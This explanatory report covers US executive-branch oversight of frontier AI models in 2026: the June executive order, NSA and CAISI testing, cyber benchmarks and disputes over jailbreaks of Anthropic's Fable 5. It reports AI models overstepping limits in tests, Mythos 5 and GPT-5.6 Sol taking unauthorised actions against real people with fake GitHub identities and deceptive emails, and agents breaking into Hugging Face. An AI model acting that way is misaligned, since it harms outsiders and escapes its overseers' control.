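# US executive branch security standards for individual frontier AI models

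## What a security standard for one AI model is, and why Washington wanted one in 2026

In 2026 the US executive branch began to decide when particular AI models could reach the public. Officials tested some models before release. They asked OpenAI to narrow one launch and ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. They later cleared both companies' products for wider use. Officials relied on an executive order, export-control rules and private agreements because Congress had passed no statute for this purpose.

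A model-level security standard is a stated test or level of protection that a particular model must meet. It differs from a duty on the company as a whole. In September 2026, for example, six technology companies agreed with the White House to put AI safety under an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). An engineer could not use that duty to judge whether a new model is fit to release.

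### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes the term as a moving, relative benchmark. Any rule that uses the term therefore has to specify how and when the threshold changes. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

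Because these models are general-purpose, the same skills can be useful or dangerous. A model that can repair a flaw in code can usually work out how to exploit it. Developers therefore rely on safeguards, measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests, or limiting who has access. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards.

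Two Anthropic products from June 2026 show how much a model's risk can depend on this layer of safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers that pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Some of those safeguards are lifted in Mythos 5, which is available to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic said that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable 5's safeguards were better than any before them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that, because Anthropic had itself judged the model too risky to release without safeguards, the public product carries much of the same risk if outsiders can easily get round them.

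### Three meanings of "security standard"

A security standard for one AI model can mean a capability threshold that determines which models get scrutiny, a requirement for how strong a model's safeguards must be, or protection of the model's files against theft or misuse. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A capability threshold is a set level of performance on a test. Evaluators give the model hacking tasks and see how far it gets, often with safeguards reduced or removed, because they want to know what the model can do rather than what it will agree to do. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), centres on this kind of standard. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model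 is a "covered frontier model" on the basis of a classified benchmark of cyber capability. On that wording, two equally capable models would get the same designation even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none.

Safeguard strength concerns how hard it should be to get dangerous help out of a model. A standard has to specify how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts they get, whether a jailbreak must work on every kind of request or only one, and whether the answer gives the attacker anything that other tools do not. The June dispute over Fable 5 was about these points. Officials acted after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do what the researchers had shown, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* described the jailbreak as potentially narrow.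 Without a published level of required strength, the two sides could both be right about the facts and still reach different conclusions.

Protecting a model's files is more a matter of ordinary security than of AI behaviour. A trained model is stored as files of parameters, or weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's classifiers. Misuse of access is a related danger. A few unauthorised users reportedly got into an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, on the day the company announced it. The June order makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but sets no level of protection for the developer's own copies. Three days later President Donald Trump issued a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with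 industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target themselves. Standards for protecting files have no purpose once an open-weight model is released, because anyone can download and run its parameters, though a capability threshold could still apply before release.

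### What an executive order can do

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can impose duties on private companies, set penalties and give people a right to sue. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it relies on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes grant.

The closing section of the June order requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and with money Congress has already appropriated. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 50 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under another law. Trump also could not have made the review compulsory by order alone. Writers at Just Security, a law and policy journal, argue that mandatory licensing would have needed either an existing statute, which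 the order does not invoke, or a new one. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, found no penalty for staying out of the review but warned that companies that did so might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts.

Orders are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden signed a broad AI order on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

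### From voluntary testing to Mythos

Testing outlived the Biden order because it was based on agreements with the companies. In 2023 the Biden White House had obtained voluntary promises of pre-release testing from leading developers. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. A NIST centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), is responsible for the work. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, and that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements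 did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

What changed the politics was a model that its own maker would not sell to the public. On 7 April 2026, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples, all since patched:

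- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem
- several flaws in the Linux kernel that the model chained together to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine

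Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before any general release. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

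The size of this leap is debatable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said within weeks that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. But in an independent test, all eight open-source models, including a very small and cheap one, spotted one of the headline flaws. Anthropic conceded in its own report on its Firefox tests that almost every successful attack relied on the same two bugs, which had since been patched. There is good evidence that the model could find real flaws in bulk, but weaker evidence that nothing else could, and the same disagreement came back in June over Fable 5.

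Officials acted before the question was settled. Within hours of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about the model. OpenAI soon announced a cyber-capable system of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic, a private company, had made a national-security judgement alone, and the government had no agreed standard for checking that judgement or applying it to the next developer. Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, commented on the June order. Tess deBlanc-Knowles noted that Anthropic had been left to invent its own risk-management process. She thought a government process would let developers know what officials expected of them and give agencies time to harden their own systems before a release.

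### The order that Trump pulled, and the one he signed

By May the White House had a draft. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described a voluntary scheme in which the government would study new models for 90 days while the NSA ran classified evaluations. A former official told the outlet that the companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier government tests, but that agencies now felt ready to test a model themselves.

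Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and the Trump adviser David Sacks had all spoken with him the previous night or that morning. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation". A tech industry source raised narrower concerns, questioning what expertise the Treasury had in software vulnerabilities and whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

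Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. A comparison with the leaked draft, which the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) quoted at length, shows what the objectors had won. The draft already included the NSA director's role and, in the same words, the clause denying any mandatory licensing. The most noticeable change was the cut in the government's access from 90 days to 30, which lawyers writing on Mondaq called the most significant change in the final version. The White House still sought to reassure people on social media: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

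### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations.
- May: CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 21 May: Trump calls off the signing of the draft order.
- 2 June: Trump signs the June order. Anthropic widens Mythos access from roughly 50 to 200 organisations.
- 5 June: Trump issues NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI for national security.
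- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department uses export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic suspends them for everyone.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic begins to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the controls. Fable 5 returns the next day.
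- 8 July: The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.
- 3 August: News breaks that the voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government early access to covered frontier models, is final. A White House official gives no details, in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
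- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- 10 September: The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 29 September: Six companies sign the White House accord. Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" and, as reported by Kumari, in *US AI accord*, to propose a federal definition within 60 days.
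- 13 October: Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders do not know.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- 28 November: The 60 days for the federal definition run out.
- Early December: The White House has still not published the framework.

### How to tell a process from a series of one-off decisions

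Officials can produce a sequence like this by following a procedure or by reacting to each model as it arrives. Five features help tell the two apart: written criteria, a named decision-maker, a fixed procedure with deadlines, equal application, and a way to contest a decision.

Written criteria state, before a model is reviewed, what would count against it, but they need not be published. Testers can apply a classified benchmark consistently, and there is a case for keeping a hacking test away from adversaries. But a developer cannot build to criteria it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials changed them. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, saw no such criteria in the summer's approvals and called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated.

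The decision-maker named in a standard has to be the person who makes the decision that matters. The June order puts the NSA director in charge of designating a model but names nobody to decide whether that model may go on sale. That is consistent with the order's denial of any licensing power, but ten days later the Commerce Department made that kind of decision about Fable 5.

Deadlines have to bind the government as well as the company. The 30-day limit on early access binds both, at least on paper. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the export controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

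Equal application means that two models with the same capabilities and equally strong safeguards get the same treatment, whoever made them. It is the hardest feature to verify, since there are few cases and no two models are alike. The government's history with Anthropic raises the question of equal treatment, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March and the two sides were still in court. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that under secret rules a president could hold back one company's model and allow a rival's, and outsiders could not show that the reason was improper.

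A company can contest a decision only if it learns the reasons and can appeal to someone other than the official who made it. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

Officials can act in good faith and still leave out some of these features. Mythos arrived before anyone had written rules for a model like it, and any government may have to act on a dangerous product before explaining why. A hurried decision can still start a process if officials then write down what they decided and why, so that the next developer can predict the outcome. The Atlantic Council noted that after the Fable 5 shutdown, the Commerce Department negotiated its terms with Anthropic in private and left no clear guidance for the next company.

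## The agencies that set the tests and run them

Six federal offices have a part in testing frontier models under the June order, and a seventh body joined them in October 2026. Only the NSA can decide that a particular model is a covered frontier model. The table shows the division of work in the Federal Register text, except for the last row, which comes from Trump's October announcement.

| Body | What it decides or does | What it only advises on |
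|---|---|---|
| NSA | Designates covered frontier models; designs the benchmark and the voluntary framework with Treasury and CISA | Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Treasury | Designs the benchmark and framework with the NSA and CISA; sets up the clearinghouse | – |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Designs the benchmark and framework with the NSA and Treasury; issues cyber-defence directives to civilian agencies | Designations; the clearinghouse |
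| ONCD, the White House cyber director's office | Nothing about a model | Benchmark and framework; designations; the clearinghouse; CISA's directives |
| The president's science adviser | Nothing about a model | Benchmark and framework; designations |
| NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI | Nothing about a model | Benchmark and framework |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and makes recommendations | – |

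The White House added the commerce secretary to the list of consulted officials between the May draft and the signed order, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that is the government's main tester of AI models, therefore has a say in how the benchmark is built, but the NSA director does not have to consult it before applying the benchmark to designate a model.

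The order provides no new money. Its only staffing provision requires the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel department, to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

### The NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect classified networks. It is part of the Pentagon, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. VandeHei writes that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the agency's Fort Meade compound, but does not say how many of them work on AI.

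The agency's specialists work in its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* described a task force set up in spring 2026 to work out how commercial models can run safely on the most highly classified networks. Besides judging models, the centre's specialists supply most of the task force's technical expertise.

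On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, noted that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. Kosiba also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or indicate whether the voluntary framework was in use. A White House official had called the framework final more than three weeks earlier. Access to all models would go beyond the programme, because the White House had told developers earlier that month that the programme would exclude open-weight models.

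ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* listed three kinds of access: use of a company-hosted service, a copy of the model inside a government-controlled environment, and use of a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba was discussing both buying and testing AI, so the remark does not show how many models the NSA wants to examine before release and how many it only wants to use.

The agency may have more influence than the order suggests. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The article did not name the models or give any criteria. If the report is right, officials have been slowing and rejecting models even though the order gives nobody the power to do so.

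### CISA, the Treasury and the White House offices

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It can order other civilian agencies to fix their systems, and the June order gave it 30 days to issue new directives of this kind. It must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. None of this gives CISA power over developers. CISA also contributes to public warnings. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that on 8 September CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

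The Treasury's clearinghouse handles software flaws after a model finds them. It is meant to keep companies and agencies from duplicating each other's scans, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. Participation is voluntary. The Treasury also helps design the benchmark, but the order does not list it among the offices that the NSA director consults about a designation.

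ONCD's formal role is only advisory, but its head, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, has been one of the most influential officials in the arrangement. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, the June order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has a similar advisory role and, as events in the autumn showed, similar influence over CAISI.

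Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* named three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four is from Commerce or NIST. The Force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the Force has 120 days to make recommendations on issues including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. Counted from the announcement, that period ends around the start of February 2027. Neither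 article mentions any power to test models or hold back their release.

### CAISI and its means

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It worked on tests, definitions and voluntary standards. In November 2024 it founded an international network on AI measurement, which now has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported.

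The mandate from that change is still in force. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also evaluates foreign models and has to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, which is advocacy and an odd task for a testing laboratory.

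By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five US developers. It had renegotiated the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported.

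The centre itself reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the press repeated the figure without a list. By then NIST's website carried only about five evaluations of particular developers' models: two joint tests with the UK's institute from before the 2025 renaming, and three of Chinese models. The rest, including those of unreleased models, are secret. The total may well be correct, but nobody outside the centre can tell whether all the evaluations were full examinations or some were quick checks.

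The centre did this on a small budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. In Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the centre lacked the companies' staff and computing power for rigorous testing. Ji thought the new agreements might help by bringing in resources. The agreements would also make the centre more dependent on the companies it tests.

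### What the published evaluations measured

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, shows the method in most detail. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May, the centre ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a technique from school testing called item response theory. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

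p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Fitting this equation to many models and tasks at once gives each model a single score, even when the models did not all take the same tests.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two. The difference came partly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported and could not have trained for, such as PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which makes it harder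 to argue that it picked the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

In July the centre went further in assessing GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards held, and scored American models, including Mythos Preview, for comparison. Two of the tests concerned hacking. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets from causing a crash towards gaining full control. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

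| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The choice of test can decide which company faces a review, and under the June order that choice is classified. Mythos Preview scores far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on the puzzles, though the gap is small enough to be chance. A 50% threshold would catch only Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but both models on the puzzles.

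CAISI tested the American models' capabilities without their outer layer of safeguards, such as classifiers, and tested safeguards on the public versions. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required building a working attack step by step but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The safeguard tests covered only jailbreaks by prompt, and CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

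The last known assessment came out on 23 July, when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary study of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The US models were unnamed, so readers could not compare Anthropic with OpenAI as they could in the GLM-5.2 report six days earlier.

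### The halt in June and the pull towards the White House

CAISI had trouble keeping a director even before the June order. A former Anthropic researcher became director in April, but the White House asked for a resignation within days, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with the company, according to the Hindustan Times. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

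Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that in the week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The White House had already made the centre take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Evaluations continued inside the government. Some officials complained that Cairncross was creating a new group to duplicate CAISI's work, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment, whichever office ran the tests.

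The halt was partial, since CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, and every evaluation CAISI is known to have published since its 2025 renaming has been of Chinese models. These evaluations include American models only for comparison. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on the centre's home page.

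Control moved towards the White House as well. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a 12 October report by The Information, said that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is accurate, the invitation came before the June halt, and Cairncross may have been speaking to CAISI as one of its managers rather than as an outsider.

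On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others saw a chance for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Either way, an informal reporting line is a poor arrangement because it leaves unclear who is responsible if a finding changes after testing but before a decision is made.

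### The cryptography statement of 2 December

On 2 December 2026, ONCD, the NSA and CISA published a joint statement about discoveries that AI models had made in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. According to a summary by The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, the agencies confirmed that US developers had recently disclosed the discoveries, which affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed them with the companies in the autumn and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain such capabilities, and urged faster upgrades. They did not name the affected systems or set a timetable.

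The NSA warned in its own notice the same day that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, backed the government's advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography. NIST issued the standards for these methods, which are designed to withstand both today's computers and future quantum machines.

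According to VandeHei, the affair began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three did.

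This is the best evidence so far that officials and rival companies can assess a danger together and agree on a public warning, but it is much weaker evidence that the agencies have a standard. They gave no criteria for when a threat becomes "immediate and widespread", and the press accounts of their statement mention no request to pause. A fourth company that made the same discovery would know that it should call the NSA, but it would know very little about what would happen next.

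### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

Supporters of NSA leadership argue that its staff have the security clearances that testing requires. To judge whether a model would help a real attacker, a tester needs to know how attackers work and which defences they can already beat, and much of that is classified. Publishing the test could also help an adversary. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts this point but criticises almost everything else about the arrangement.

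CAISI's formal mandate is for unclassified work, but when it signed its May agreements, Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing would take place in classified environments. Clearances alone therefore do not settle the matter in the NSA's favour. Scale is a stronger argument, because a centre with $10 million a year cannot examine every new frontier model in depth. The encryption affair also required codebreakers, whom the NSA has and CAISI does not.

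The NSA also has its own interests, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits from unpatched flaws and from models its rivals cannot get. It was using Mythos Preview by April, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, while its parent department was trying to shut Anthropic out as a supplier. The Center for AI Safety noted a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that the NSA's interests affected a decision about a model. Hickok complains that nobody could, because the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

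The civilian side has a good technical record. CAISI published its methods and margins of error, and it found that a developer had described its own model too favourably. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that government testers found weaknesses serious enough to make the company restructure its safeguards. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources. The companies' praise deserves some discount, since a small civilian tester with voluntary agreements is less of a burden to them than an intelligence agency that might delay a launch. Still, Anthropic's redesign shows that government testing has led to real changes in safeguards.

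The record contradicts the argument that a civilian agency would be independent. White House officials removed a director, took down an announcement and stopped the reports, and no law prevented this. Both bodies answer to the president, so moving the work back to CAISI would not by itself protect findings from political pressure.

For a while, CAISI gave outsiders a way to compare developers. It keeps PortBench and its set of malicious hacking requests private, but the models' scores are public. The NSA could likewise release the results of a classified benchmark while keeping the questions secret.

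## How a model is designated, reviewed and shared before release

Section 3 of the June order describes, in a few hundred words, how a model gets from the developer's laboratory to its first outside users. Officials put the details in the voluntary framework, which the White House has not published. They went through the framework with a small group of AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who then described it to reporters.

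Axios' *Scoop* drew on several people briefed on the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, repeated some of Axios' points and had a separate source for the lack of clear definitions. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, covered which companies the framework would probably affect. The accounts largely agree, but the reporters may have spoken to the same people, so everything in the middle column below is still unconfirmed.

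| Subject | Reported content of the August framework | Text of the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Closed models only (Axios, Ramkumar) | No distinction between open and closed |
| Capability | "State of the art", with no clear definition (Axios, Nolan) | A threshold on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Risk | A national security risk, again with no clear definition (Axios, Nolan) | Nothing beyond the cyber threshold |
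| Stage | As close to release as possible (Axios, Nolan) | Models "under development" |
| Storage | High-security environments, with detailed logs of who has access (Axios) | "Appropriate" security and confidentiality requirements |
| Staff | Limits on access by "employees" (Axios), probably the developer's own (Nolan) | Nothing |
| Reviewers | Various officials, not a single office (Axios, Nolan) | The NSA director designates; the order names nobody to run the review |

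### The developer makes the first move

The developer starts the procedure because the order gives officials no power to demand a model. Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for this request.

The reported preference for launch-ready models means that testers see roughly what customers will get and do not spend weeks on a version the developer is about to replace. But a late test leaves little time to fix anything, and by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. Nolan calls this internal use a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. Internal use can be dangerous. OpenAI researchers traced their agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to tests of an unreleased model in early May. A review in the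 last month before launch would come too late to prevent such an incident.

A developer also has to decide whether its model is advanced enough to submit. People familiar with the August meeting told Ramkumar that the framework would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. They also expected developers and the White House to disagree about what "state of the art" means. A company that reads the phrase narrowly can opt out without breaking any rule. Industry executives have said this would be risky, particularly if someone found a safety problem after release.

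In September CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company submitted its Astra model for review. But developers do not have to disclose that they took part, and officials do not have to publish results, so outsiders cannot list the models that have gone through the procedure.

### What a cyber benchmark measures

A cyber benchmark is a set of hacking tasks with a rule for scoring them. Testers typically run it in an isolated computer system and give the model software tools. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tests models on skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography.

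CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 used two hacking tests. The CTF-Archive puzzles cover a broad range of skills, and a model usually proves it has solved one by finding a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench is much narrower but gives partial credit. The assessment also includes the latest scores CAISI is known to have published for named American models, which predate the models Anthropic released in September and November.

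Scores on tests of this size are imprecise. If the tasks are a random sample of those the testers might have used, the 95% margin of error on a pass-or-fail test is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For Mythos Preview's 65.6% on the 285 puzzles, this gives about 5.5 percentage points either way. For its 57.2% on the 41 ExploitBench tasks the margin could be as wide as 15 points, although partial credit probably makes it narrower. A model that scores close to a threshold could therefore be designated or not because of the particular tasks in the test. Neither the order nor the press accounts explain how the NSA would treat a borderline score.

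Test conditions also affect scores. A model usually scores higher with more attempts, more computing power or better tools, or when testers switch off its safeguards. In July, the UK institute turned off key safety classifiers and gave models internet access during cyber tests. Nolan reported that it later counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, but the harm to outsiders is still a strong argument for the isolated environments that the August framework reportedly requires.

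The number of flaws a model finds in real software is a poor substitute for a benchmark, because it depends partly on how much computing time the developer used and which programs it searched. Anthropic said that in the two months after it announced Mythos, the model found 6,202 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. That is good evidence that the model is useful, but another developer's total would not be comparable.

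### What secrecy adds to the test, and what it costs

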